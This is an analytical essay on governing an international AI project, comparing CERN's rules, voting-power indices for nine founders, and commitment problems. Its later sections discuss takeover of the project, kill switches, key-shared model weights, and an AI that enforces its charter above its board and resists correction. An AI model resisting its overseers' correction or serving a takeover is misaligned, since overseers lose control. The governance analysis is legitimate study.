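An outvoted government had little to fear from CERN, because the Convention forbids work for military requirements and requires CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them available. Outvoted states could read the same papers as the majority, and so could states that never joined. In the late 1950s CERN also looked into fusion, which Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had been researching in secret, mainly for weapons, but it decided to concentrate on accelerators.

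Members could also keep their own laboratories. Italy, for example, built an accelerator at Frascati during the same years. Under the Convention, CERN must cooperate with national laboratories and avoid repeating their work.

Members' costs were limited and often optional. Under the 1953 treaty, no member had to pay for a supplementary programme. The 1971 version lets states choose which programmes to join, as long as at least one is part of the basic programme.

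This freedom shrank as the machines became larger. When the Council approved the Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP) in 1981, it put the machine in the basic programme, so every member had to take part and none could vote against it. The LHC had the same status. In return, the Council fixed the total budget below the sum of the two budgets that CERN's laboratories had received before, according to *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN* (2015). Earlier projects had each brought a larger budget, but now CERN had to build the new machine by spending less on everything else, and governments knew roughly what they would pay.

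*Towards the European strategy for particle physics* reports that some newer members of CERN used their membership to support their case for joining the European Union. That helps explain why a small country might pay for a laboratory where it has few scientists.

### How large payers press their case

Large payers have rarely needed to win a vote, because they can refuse to pay. In the 1960s CERN planned a 300 GeV proton accelerator, more than ten times as powerful as its existing one, at a second site. Several countries wanted to host it. In June 1968 Britain announced that it would not take part, and the members still could not agree on a site. The British engineer John Adams then proposed building the machine next to the existing laboratory, where the old accelerator could feed it. Equal votes had not settled the dispute, but the cheaper design ended the contest over the site and persuaded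 Britain to join. The Council approved the project in 1971.

Britain used a similar threat in the 1980s. A committee under the biologist John Kendrew recommended in 1985 that the country stay in CERN but pay about a quarter less. The Council responded with a review, led by the French physicist Anatole Abragam, which looked for savings in how CERN was run. Britain stayed without getting the recommended cut.

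In June 1994, 17 of the 19 members were ready to approve the LHC, an overwhelming majority on a strict count of equal votes. But Germany and Britain held out, arguing that France and Switzerland gained most from having CERN on their territory. The Council approved the machine that December, after the two host countries had promised extra money and the members had agreed to let the budget fall behind inflation.

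The next dispute is over the Future Circular Collider, a proposed ring of about 91 kilometres that would succeed the LHC. In 2024 Germany's research ministry said it could not afford its expected share of €4–5 billion. CERN put the total at about €16 billion, and three other members said they were undecided, according to Research Professional News' *After Germany lambasts plan from Europe’s nuclear research organisation*. If Germany refused to pay and the others shared the gap, their payments would rise by about a quarter. In December 2025 private donors pledged around €860 million, well short of Germany's expected share. The Council is due to decide on construction in about 2028.

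Members also watch how much of their money comes back in contracts. For the year to February 2027, CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* lists France and Italy as "well balanced" on supply contracts, and Germany and Britain as "poorly balanced". This gives the German and British governments, which have often complained about cost, another grievance.

### Leaving, returning and losing access

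The Convention did not let members leave for the first seven years. Yugoslavia left in 1961, as soon as that period ended. Spain joined in the same year, left in 1969 because it found the payments too high for the little its physicists gained, and returned in 1983. Spain's departure did not threaten CERN, because the other members paid slightly more. Returning required the consent of every member. A late joiner must also help pay for equipment that the others have already bought, so a country that waits until a machine is finished still pays part of its cost.

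Russia was never a member and had no vote, but it was an observer and sent many scientists and parts for the experiments. The Council suspended its observer status in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and let the cooperation agreement lapse on 30 November 2024. About 500 scientists at Russian institutes lost access to the machines, though they could still read the results. CERN kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory near Moscow.

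If an AI monopoly cut off a country in the same way, that country would lose access to the AI systems themselves and have a strong reason to build its own. A member that left would be even more dangerous, because its scientists might take with them the monopoly's methods or even a copy of the model weights.

### Whether the rules would suit an AI monopoly

CERN makes very little that anyone would want to seize. Its accelerators are enormous, fixed in place and useless for governing a country, and its discoveries are public. An AI monopoly would keep its most valuable product secret, could not let members run rival laboratories, and might decide the military balance between them. It would therefore lack most of the features that have let governments tolerate being outvoted at CERN.

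Higher stakes would also make votes worth buying. A government could cover the full dues of CERN's 13 smallest payers for about 155 million francs a year, less than Britain pays for its one vote. No government has reason to do that to choose an accelerator, but one that wanted control over superintelligence would find the price low. It could offer those states loans or protection instead. Counting votes a second time, weighted by payments, would make buying votes harder.

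A state that takes no part in an optional CERN programme usually cannot vote on it, which is reasonable when the only stake is money. The same rule would not work as well for an AI project, because if the project trained a dangerous model, a state that had refused to pay for it could suffer as much as those that had paid.

Outsiders would have few ways to object to an AI monopoly with CERN's legal privileges. *Overview of the Governance Structure of CERN*, by Jean-Michel Favre of CERN's legal service, lists immunity from national courts among them, along with premises that national authorities may not enter freely. In 2008 people who feared the LHC would create black holes that could destroy the Earth went to court in the United States and at the European Court of Human Rights, and failed to stop the collider. Physicists had good grounds for thinking those fears baseless, but fears about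 a new AI model might be much better founded, and a similar immunity would leave the people who had them with nowhere to take their case.

Two of CERN's less noticed terms would be risky in an AI treaty. The 1953 conference recommended that the host state keep the right to take "all appropriate measures in the interest of its security" during an international emergency in Europe. If an AI monopoly kept its model weights in the host state, a similar clause could let the host take over the monopoly when the other members most needed protection from the host. Under the Convention, the host would also manage the closure if CERN were dissolved, and members would divide the remaining assets in proportion to what they had paid, which would work for money and chips but not for model weights.

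CERN's rules would fit a joint institute for AI safety research much better than a laboratory that builds frontier models. The institute's results would be more useful if everyone could read them, and a state that lost a vote there would lose little. The founders could give member states equal votes in the institute and govern the laboratory by stricter rules. But some safety research also shows how to make models more capable, so the institute's work could not always be kept separate from the laboratory's.

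The founders might copy CERN's double count for the frontier laboratory itself, so that neither many small states nor a few rich ones could decide alone. This works at CERN because its largest member pays only a fifth of the budget. The United States accounts for roughly 60% of the combined output of the nine countries in Forethought's plan. If the nine paid in proportion to income, requiring approval from members that pay 51% of the budget would give the United States a veto that no other member had. A 25% ceiling on each member's share, like the one in CERN's 1953 treaty, would remove that veto, but the other eight would then have to pay nearly twice as much, and the United States would have to accept a minority stake in a project it might be able to build alone.

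## One AI project under four voting rules

A member's share of the votes is a poor guide to how often it can change a decision. The calculations below apply four voting rules to the nine founders of Forethought's proposed AI project, since the rules are easier to compare when the members stay the same. Three of the rules come from the IMF, the Security Council and CERN. The fourth is Forethought's own rule for major decisions, which combines weighted votes with a count of founders.

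### Measuring voting power

Suppose a committee has three members. A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a decision needs 51. Three groups can pass a decision: A with B, A with C, and all three together. A is critical to all of these groups, because each would fall short without A's votes. B and C are each critical only to their two-member group with A. A therefore holds three of the five critical positions.

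A member's Banzhaf index is its share of the critical positions. A therefore has 60% of the voting power, and B and C have 20% each, although B has 49 times as many votes as C. If the threshold rose to 67, every decision would need both A and B, so they would have 50% each and C would have none.

Luxembourg was once in C's position. From 1958 to 1972 the six countries of the European Economic Community had 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1 votes, and a decision needed 12. The five larger countries' votes always added up to an even number, so Luxembourg's one vote could never turn 11 into 12.

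Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace the index to the British psychiatrist and geneticist Lionel Penrose, who published a version of it in 1946, when many people hoped the new United Nations would grow into a world government. The American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965 while criticising weighted voting in legislatures.

A Security Council decision needs all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected ones, if an abstention counts as a vote against. There are 848 combinations of at least four elected members, so each permanent member is critical 848 times. An elected member is critical only when exactly three of the other nine vote in favour, which happens in 84 combinations. Of the 5 × 848 + 10 × 84 = 5,080 critical positions, each permanent member therefore has 16.7% of the power and each elected member about 1.7%.

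The same rule can be written as weighted voting. Wolfram's *Power Voting Systems Like the United Nations Security Council* explains that giving each permanent member seven votes and each elected member one, with 39 needed to pass, produces the same results.

### The nine founders

The United States would have 52 votes. The plan gives the other eight founders 15 votes in total, assumed here to be split equally, so each has 1.875. Only founders vote, so the total is 67. The last column gives the chance that a decision would pass if every founder voted by tossing a coin.

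| Rule | Who can pass a decision | US power | Power of each other founder | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted votes, simple majority | The US alone | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Weighted votes, 85% threshold (as at the IMF) | The US and any three others | 56.6% | 5.4% | 43% |
| Two thirds of weighted votes and six of the nine founders (Forethought) | The US and any five others | 24.9% | 9.4% | 18% |
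| Six of the nine founders, with vetoes for the US, the Netherlands and Japan (as on the Security Council) | Those three and any three others | 22.6% | 22.6% with a veto, 5.4% without | 8% |
| One vote each, simple majority (as at CERN) | Any five | 11.1% | 11.1% | 50% |

Under a weighted simple majority, the United States would win every vote even if all eight allies opposed it, so the allies would have no formal voting power.

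An 85% threshold requires 56.95 of the 67 votes, so the United States would be 4.95 short. Two allies would bring 3.75 votes and three would bring 5.625, so it would need three. It could choose any three of the eight and would replace an ally that asked for too much. This assumes that the eight split their 15 votes equally. If they split them in proportion to the size of their economies, Germany and Japan would be enough.

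Forethought's rule for major decisions requires 44.67 votes, which the United States has by itself and the other eight founders together do not. A major decision also needs the support of five other founders, so any four of the eight can block it. The rule therefore works like the Security Council's would with a single permanent member. The United States' 52% gives it the same power over major decisions as any share above one third of the founders' votes would, so American negotiators could accept a smaller share and lose influence only over ordinary decisions.

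The fourth rule adds vetoes for the Netherlands and Japan as an illustration. Both make equipment that chip factories need, and they might ask for a veto in return for supplying it. American power would fall only slightly, from 24.9% to 22.6%, but the chance of passing a decision would fall by more than half. With vetoes for South Korea and Germany as well, that chance would be under 3%, and Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would each have 1.3% of the power.

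The index can mislead when used to compare voting rules because, as Felsenthal and Machover point out, it measures each member's share of the total power, and that total changes with the rule. If the founders moved from Forethought's rule to equal votes, New Zealand's share would rise only from 9.4% to 11.1%, but the chance that its vote decided the outcome would roughly double, from about 14% to 27%. Under unanimity, each founder would also have an 11.1% share, but almost no proposals would pass.

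### Other indices give other answers

Researchers have proposed several indices of voting power, which can give very different results. Abe (2026), in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*, compares a permanent member of the Security Council with an elected one. The permanent member has about 100 times as much power on the Shapley–Shubik index, 10 times as much on the Banzhaf index and 2.5 times as much on the Deegan–Packel index. Abe notes that critics of a voting rule have an incentive to choose the index that makes it look most unequal, while supporters have an incentive to choose the one that makes it look least unequal.

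Power indices also give different results for the AI project. Under Forethought's rule for major decisions, the United States has 25% of the power on the Banzhaf index, 44% on the Shapley–Shubik index and 17% on the Deegan–Packel index. A member's Shapley–Shubik score is the share of all possible orderings in which its arrival turns a losing group into a winning one. For the United States, this happens whenever at least five others come before it. The Deegan–Packel index counts only the smallest winning groups and divides the credit equally within each.

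Felsenthal and Machover reject the Deegan–Packel index because it rests on an implausible account of how groups bargain. They think the Banzhaf index measures a member's influence over what a body does, while the Shapley–Shubik index measures the share of a fixed prize that a member can expect. An AI monopoly would make both kinds of decision. Releasing a model would affect every member, including those who voted against it, so the Banzhaf index suits that vote. Dividing a limited supply of chips is closer to sharing a prize, so the Shapley–Shubik index fits better there, and the American advantage may be nearer 44%.

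### The summary and the draft treaty disagree

Forethought's summary says that major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty in the same document requires only two thirds of the votes. Under that rule, if only founders voted, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes (77.6%) and could make every major decision alone. Major decisions under the draft include choosing the company that builds AGI, limiting what the AI may be loyal to, and amending the treaty.

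The United States might then reach two thirds alone, depending on who bought the remaining equity. The plan reserves 10% for countries in good standing and opens 23% to later buyers, but companies that buy equity get no votes. It is also unclear whether countries in good standing would have votes without becoming members, because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership.

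| Who votes | Total votes | US share | Two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Founders and countries that buy the whole 23% | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| All of these | 100 | 52% | No |

In the second case, companies have bought the whole 23% and the United States is less than one percentage point above two thirds. If other countries bought slightly more than 1% of the equity, the United States would lose the power to decide alone. The founders would therefore care a lot about who bought those shares, although the plan treats the sale mainly as a way to raise money.

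If all the equity voted, the nine founders together would hold 67%, just above the 66.67% they needed. One refusal would leave them short, but the United States might easily find the votes elsewhere. If China bought the whole 23%, the two countries would hold 75% and could amend the treaty against the wishes of the other eight founders. The clause requiring six founders to agree would prevent this, so its absence from the draft matters a great deal.

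An 85% threshold would not give the eight allies a veto, even if they all voted the same way. Together they would hold exactly 15% of the full equity, so a decision backed by everyone else would get exactly 85% and pass. A single buyer of the 23% would have a veto.

The list of major decisions also omits the project's powers to change the size of training run that the ban covers and to approve a large run by someone else. If these were ordinary decisions, the United States could use its simple majority to let an American company train a frontier model outside the project, which would end the monopoly without any amendment. The draft says only that major decisions "include" the ones it names, so the founders might agree to add these.

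Enforcement is on the list of major decisions, so the United States could block any attempt to punish it for breaking the treaty. The founders could require a member to abstain from votes about its own conduct. A two-thirds majority of the remaining 15 votes would then take six of the other eight founders. The UN Charter contains a similar rule, which members of the Security Council have mostly stopped following.

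### What the index leaves out

The calculations treat every combination of votes as equally likely. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this assumption on American and European elections and rejected it. Their data concern citizens choosing between parties, but the assumption fits governments no better. If it did, the Security Council would pass only 2.6% of drafts. The real Council passes most of those it votes on, because governments negotiate first and seldom call a vote they expect to lose.

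The difference affects how many votes large countries should get. Penrose thought that each nation's power in a world assembly should be proportional to the square root of its population. If people vote as if by coin toss, a voter's chance of deciding the national result falls only with the square root of the number of voters. Among the nine founders, Penrose's rule would give the United States about 25% of the power, as Forethought's rule for major decisions does. Gelman and colleagues found that close results are rarer in large electorates than the coin model predicts, and concluded that votes proportional to population are basically fair. That would give the United States about 45% of the votes.

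Alliances can change the results even more. If Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand always voted with the United States, the five would need only one more founder to pass a major decision under Forethought's rule. Together they would have 79% of the power, and each of the other four founders would have about 5%. If the eight founders other than the United States voted as a bloc instead, the bloc and the United States would each have 50% of the power under either the 85% rule or Forethought's. The bloc would have all the power under equal votes and none under a weighted simple majority.

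In *In Defence of Voting Power Analysis*, Felsenthal and Machover (2003) answer such objections by arguing that the index describes only the power a member gets from the rule itself. Such a measure is useful to people writing a treaty, who cannot know which governments will be friendly in 20 years, but less useful for predicting who will get their way next month.

The index also leaves out what members could do besides voting. New Zealand and the Netherlands have the same voting power under every rule in the table except the one with extra vetoes, but only the Netherlands could stop the supply of ASML's chipmaking machines. The United States would provide more than three quarters of the founders' money and host half of the computers. Even with one ninth of the votes, it could threaten to withdraw, as Britain did at CERN with much less at stake.

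Expertise would give some members influence that is harder to see. Before voting on whether to release a model, the governments would read the results of safety tests that the contracted company had probably run. If that company was American, U.S. officials could question its engineers informally, while an Australian delegate might have only the written report.

Control over the model weights could matter more than any of these votes. Forethought wants to encrypt the weights, if technically feasible, so that using them would require the agreement of six of the nine founders. Under this separate rule, each founder would have an equal vote, so the United States would hold one ninth of the power. A government that won a vote under the draft treaty could still be unable to unlock the model.

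### Which rule each founding route would produce

Rivals that founded a monopoly by consent would probably insist on vetoes, as the Soviet Union did at the UN. If China joined the nine founders with a veto like America's, and major decisions needed seven of the ten votes, China and the US would each have 20% of the voting power. The chance of passing a decision would be 9%, half the chance without China. Deadlock would be common, so the two governments would need to agree in advance on what happens when no decision passes.

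A narrow coalition would be more likely to weight votes by financial contribution and then limit its leader by setting a higher threshold for major decisions. Intelsat, the model for Forethought's project, did this in its early years. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, which required some European support. After 60 days of disagreement, some of these decisions needed only 8.5 points, which the United States could get without Europe. With the same thresholds in Forethought's project, the United States would need seven of its eight allies at first and five after 60 days. The strictness of the threshold would depend on how badly the United States needed the allies when they negotiated.

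An imposed monopoly might have no votes, or a council in which the ruler held more than half the votes. The ruler scores 100% on the index in both cases. The council could still be worth having, because its other members would hear about some plans in advance and could argue against them.

CERN's equal votes are the hardest rule to connect with any of the routes. Large countries accepted them where being outvoted did them little harm. The United States and China would have little reason to accept them for superintelligence, and a conqueror would have none. Equal votes are more likely to appear as one half of a double rule, as in Forethought's summary, where only the count of founders stops the largest investor from deciding alone.

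## Keeping founding terms in force as the monopoly grows stronger

An AI monopoly would probably become more powerful after its founders had agreed on its terms. As its models improved, the state that hosted them, or the managers who ran them, would need everyone else less. Founders who expect this have reason to doubt, when they sign, that the terms will last. Political scientists call this the commitment problem. A promise is hard to believe if its maker will later have both the power and the motive to break it.

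### Why a rising power's promises are hard to believe

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows how the problem can start a war between two states that understand each other perfectly. The state that is growing stronger may want to promise moderation, but once it is stronger it can demand more, and it will. The declining state attacks early because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

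Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Even if a stronger Russia never attacked, it could have pushed harder in the Balkans and endangered Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised not to do this, but nobody could have made it keep the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he doesn't claim that it caused the war by itself.

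Powell (2006) shows in *War as a Commitment Problem* that such bargains break down when the shift in power from one round of bargaining to the next is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting.

Suppose a host and its allies share benefits worth 100 units a year. An open break, in which the allies might withhold chipmaking machines and seize the data centres on their territory, would permanently destroy a fifth of that, and the winner would take the rest. If the allies have an even chance of winning today, a break is worth 40 units a year to them on average. If their chance will fall to 20% next year, the host could then expect 64 units a year from a break, so it would never leave them more than 36. Patient allies would do better to break now. If their chance fell only to 30%, the host could leave them as much as 44, and the partnership could survive. With patient allies, it can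 survive only if their chance falls by no more than 25 percentage points.

Powell also describes a later model by Fearon, in which two states bargain over land that brings military strength. If each piece of land changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the weaker state gives up one piece after another and never fights. War can come when one piece, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds sharply. In an AI project, if the host's advantage grew a little every month, the allies might never find it worthwhile to leave, and could lose most of what the founding terms gave them. A sudden advance, such as a system able to do nearly all AI research, might instead lead them to leave.

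Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups, so it could also operate inside the project. A board that expects to lose the power to dismiss its managers has reason to dismiss them while it still can, and managers who foresee this have reason to seize control first.

### How the problem affects each founding route

Rivals that agree to create a monopoly close their own laboratories, so they lose the means to start again quickly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that AI agreements based on verification are probably more stable than they look, because a state that suddenly broke one would struggle to build a large lead and so would gain less by cheating. A joint laboratory lacks this protection, because whoever seized it would have the lead immediately.

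In a narrow coalition, the allies have to worry about the host, while excluded states have reason to fear the coalition as a whole. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war. The coalition's promises to outsiders may therefore matter as much as its members' promises to one another.

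A would-be conqueror needs to make its promises believable before it wins, because rivals have to decide whether to resist while they still can. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how a state whose AI would let it easily trample others could credibly commit not to. It also examines how to limit such commitments to reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty, since a leader that could prove it was keeping any promise might otherwise face ever larger demands.

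### Giving away the sources of power

Fearon notes that a rising state can avoid attack by handing over or limiting the sources of its new strength. In the old European balance of power, a state that gained territory was supposed to let its rivals make compensating gains.

*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) models states that can negotiate over weapons and other sources of power as well as over the prize itself. In the basic version, war never occurs, however fast power shifts. It can occur when third parties or domestic politics interfere, or when the sources of power also have other uses. Chadefaux's historical examples had mixed results. The removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962 avoided a war, but Germany declared war on France four days after the French prime minister ordered troops back 10 kilometres from the German border on 30 July 1914.

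An AI project would be a harder case than the basic model because it would have many members and much of its strength would lie in know-how that nobody can hand back. Forethought's safeguards still follow the same logic by taking chips and weights out of the host's sole control and limiting what the AI will do.

### Safeguards on chips, weights and the AI

Forethought would put half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries, whose governments would have to protect their share. If the United States took over the project, it would get only half of the chips. But half may be enough, because if software keeps improving as fast as Sytsma estimates, half of the chips a year from now could do about twice as much work as all of them do today. The United States could also add chips that its own companies hold outside the project.

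Leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. Any one government could then stop a takeover if it noticed in time and was willing to lose the AI services its own hospitals and tax offices relied on. But any one government could also shut the project down wrongly. If each of the nine had a 1% chance a year of doing so through error, blackmail or a coup at home, there would be about a 60% chance of at least one wrongful shutdown in ten years. Requiring several governments to agree would make wrongful shutdowns rarer but a real takeover harder to stop.

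Forethought doubts that the United States would accept these switches. *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a footnoted copy of the proposal, credits Lukas Finnveden with a milder alternative, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the founders owned chips in proportion to their investment, the eight allies together would own about 22% of the founders' chips. Destroying those would slow a host that had seized the project, but would probably not stop it.

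Another safeguard would give each founder part of the key to the encrypted model weights. The footnotes suggest dividing the key with a mathematical method called Shamir's secret sharing. With a threshold of six, any six of the nine holders could rebuild the key, and any five would learn nothing from their parts. Governments would need less courage to use this safeguard than a kill switch, since they would only have to refuse to unlock the model. But once they have unlocked a model to use it, they depend on whoever runs the machines, and the company that trained it would know how to train another.

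The remaining safeguard is the model specification, the document that sets out how the AI should behave. The draft treaty says the specification should prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. If this worked, the AI would refuse a host's order to help it take over, and no other government would have to act in time to stop it.

The board would have to write the rule, the contracted company train the AI to follow it, and the other members check that it had. Checking is probably the weakest step. *Demonstrating Restraint* says several technical problems must still be solved before countries can show one another that their AI systems comply with such rules. The wording also leaves a gap, because a rule against loyalty to any single country or person would allow an AI loyal to five allied governments or to a company.

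The draft would also make the project the legal owner of the models, so the host would have no right to use them on its own. Clear legal limits help other governments agree that a breach has occurred, but they can't prevent one, and the United States might even have enough votes to change them.

### An AI that enforces its charter

Past institutions have drifted from their founding terms partly because they relied on people to apply them. Officials retire, their successors read the rules differently, and strong members stop obeying clauses that nobody enforces, as happened with the Security Council's abstention rule.

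An AI trained to uphold a charter would not retire, and copies of it could staff every office and refuse an illegal order in all of them at once. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI agents could help people make credible commitments, because they can act on complicated conditions that are hard to cover in an ordinary contract. If the AI had the aims its designers intended, a charter enforced this way could last longer than any past constitution. This is an inference, since nobody has built such a system.

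How well an AI protected the founding terms would depend largely on whose instructions it put first. In its note on world government, Forethought says the most obvious approach is to give the project's board ultimate authority, including when the AI's constitution is unclear or the board wants to change it. An AI built that way would protect the terms from everyone except the board. A host that controlled the board could rewrite the terms, and the AI would enforce the new ones. An AI that put the charter above the board would resist such changes, but then nobody could correct the founders' mistakes.

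Suppose the European empires had founded such a monopoly in 1900, with a charter that recognised their colonies. Colonised peoples ended imperial rule partly by striking, refusing to cooperate, and persuading voters and soldiers in Europe. None of these methods would have worked on an AI that followed the charter. An AI could likewise make permanent the injustice that Forethought admits in the founding group it proposes.

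Terms that seem sensible at first can also become unsuitable later. Forethought recommends fixed voting shares because populations could grow very quickly after AGI, for example through digital citizens. Under one person, one vote, the country whose population grew fastest could take power. But Forethought concedes that fixed shares might eventually become very disproportionate.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that the ability to make credible commitments is "dual-use". An AI that reliably kept the charter's promises to members could also reliably carry out the charter's threats against outsiders, even if every government involved wanted to back down.

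The founders could reduce these dangers by locking in only a few terms, such as the ban on loyalty to one state or person and the procedure for amendments, and leaving votes and shares open to change. They would then probably argue most about the amendment procedure, because it would determine who could change everything else.

### Interim terms and the example of Intelsat

Temporary terms with a fixed date for renegotiation are another way to avoid locking in mistakes. Forethought favours them because designing a government for a world with superintelligence is very hard, and people should be able to do it better after more thought and with help from AI.

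Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes an interim arrangement that worked. In 1964 the United States got 60.1% of the votes in Intelsat, the satellite organisation, and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Comsat, a private company created under an American law, managed the system. In return for quick and favourable terms, the United States promised to negotiate permanent terms later.

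Those negotiations began in 1969, and the permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share at 40%, however much the United States used the system. They also transferred management from Comsat to Intelsat by 1979 and made it easier for members to set up separate regional systems.

The United States accepted this because all sides expected its technological lead to shrink. The Americans wanted control of the early choices, especially the type of satellite, and cared less about what came afterwards. The Europeans couldn't build a rival system in 1964 but expected to bargain from a stronger position later. American negotiators still tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. Forethought recognises that AGI might instead make American dominance grow over time, which would give the United States less reason to trade away later influence.

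### Who has bargaining power when the date arrives

Forethought's draft treaty requires permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. To count as AGI under the treaty, AI must be able to do people's work and do it more cheaply than they do. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when this had happened. A host that liked the interim terms could delay the start of the five years by arguing that people were still cheaper at some task. The committee might have to rule on that argument, so it would matter a great deal who appointed its members.

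Before AGI, the allies can threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, researchers and money. Five years after AGI, the host may have enough chips, and AI may do the research and earn the money. The allies may also have closed the laboratories they would need to start again, so they could have very little to bargain with when the deadline arrives.

This is less likely if AI progress is slower. MacAskill says in a footnote that he has become more hesitant about an international project since first writing the proposal, partly because he now thinks it more likely that a software-only intelligence explosion would be relatively muted. If so, the leader's advantage might shrink as it did in satellites, and the deadline could work much as Intelsat's did.

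Bargaining power also depends on what happens if the talks fail, which the draft does not settle. If the interim terms continued, the United States would keep its 52% and could block any change. If the treaty lapsed, the other members would lose their rights while the host kept the machines on its territory. The founders could choose a default that is worse for the host, such as a ban on unlocking new models until permanent terms are agreed, but this would be effective only if the locks still worked.

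The founders could also renegotiate earlier, perhaps when AI first does half of the project's research, and again after AGI. At the earlier date, the allies would still have something the host needed. Forethought's reason for waiting is that people will understand more later, but there is a risk that most of them will have lost their influence by then.

### Earning acceptance later

A monopoly founded by conquest or by a few states could win acceptance later, as the American-led order did in West Germany and Japan. An AI monopoly could try to do the same by sharing benefits, admitting new members or asking people to ratify a constitution.

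The benefits that Forethought's draft promises outsiders in good standing, including a fair share of newly valuable resources, could greatly improve people's lives. But a ruler who can stop the payments next year has given up no power. Chadefaux cites research on rulers who made their promises believable by handing over political power, through a parliament or a wider right to vote, so that the weaker side would have a say later.

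The table applies this idea to the three kinds of offer.

| Offer | Easy to take back | Harder to take back |
|---|---|---|
| Shared benefits | Yearly payments and access to models | Chips and data centres on the recipients' territory |
| New members | Seats on a board that the founders can outvote | Kill switches and parts of the key to the weights |
| A constitution | A referendum that the ruler may ignore | Ratification by each country, with a real right to refuse |

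Forethought's plan gives kill switches and parts of the weights only to the founders, so countries that joined later would have votes but no physical control over the project. Extending these safeguards to them would make the offer more believable but the project more fragile. If thirty governments held switches, each with the same 1% yearly chance of misusing its switch, the risk of a wrongful shutdown within ten years would rise from about 60% to 95%.

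Ratification would mean little if a country that voted no had to accept the constitution anyway. The monopoly could still enforce its ban on frontier training in that country, on the ground that such training endangers everyone, but leave its courts, taxes and armed forces alone. Voters would also need news sources that the monopoly's AI did not control, because otherwise the monopoly could produce the approval it cited as evidence of its right to rule.

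An offer is also more credible if a ruler makes it while it still needs other countries' factories and researchers, because those countries can punish it for breaking its word. A ruler that no longer needs anyone could make the same offer sincerely and have no good way to prove it. Forethought mentions that a dominant project might give power back, for example by publishing its models or giving the weights to political leaders. Other governments would trust this more than any promise, but it would probably end the monopoly and spread the dangerous technology that the monopoly was meant to contain.
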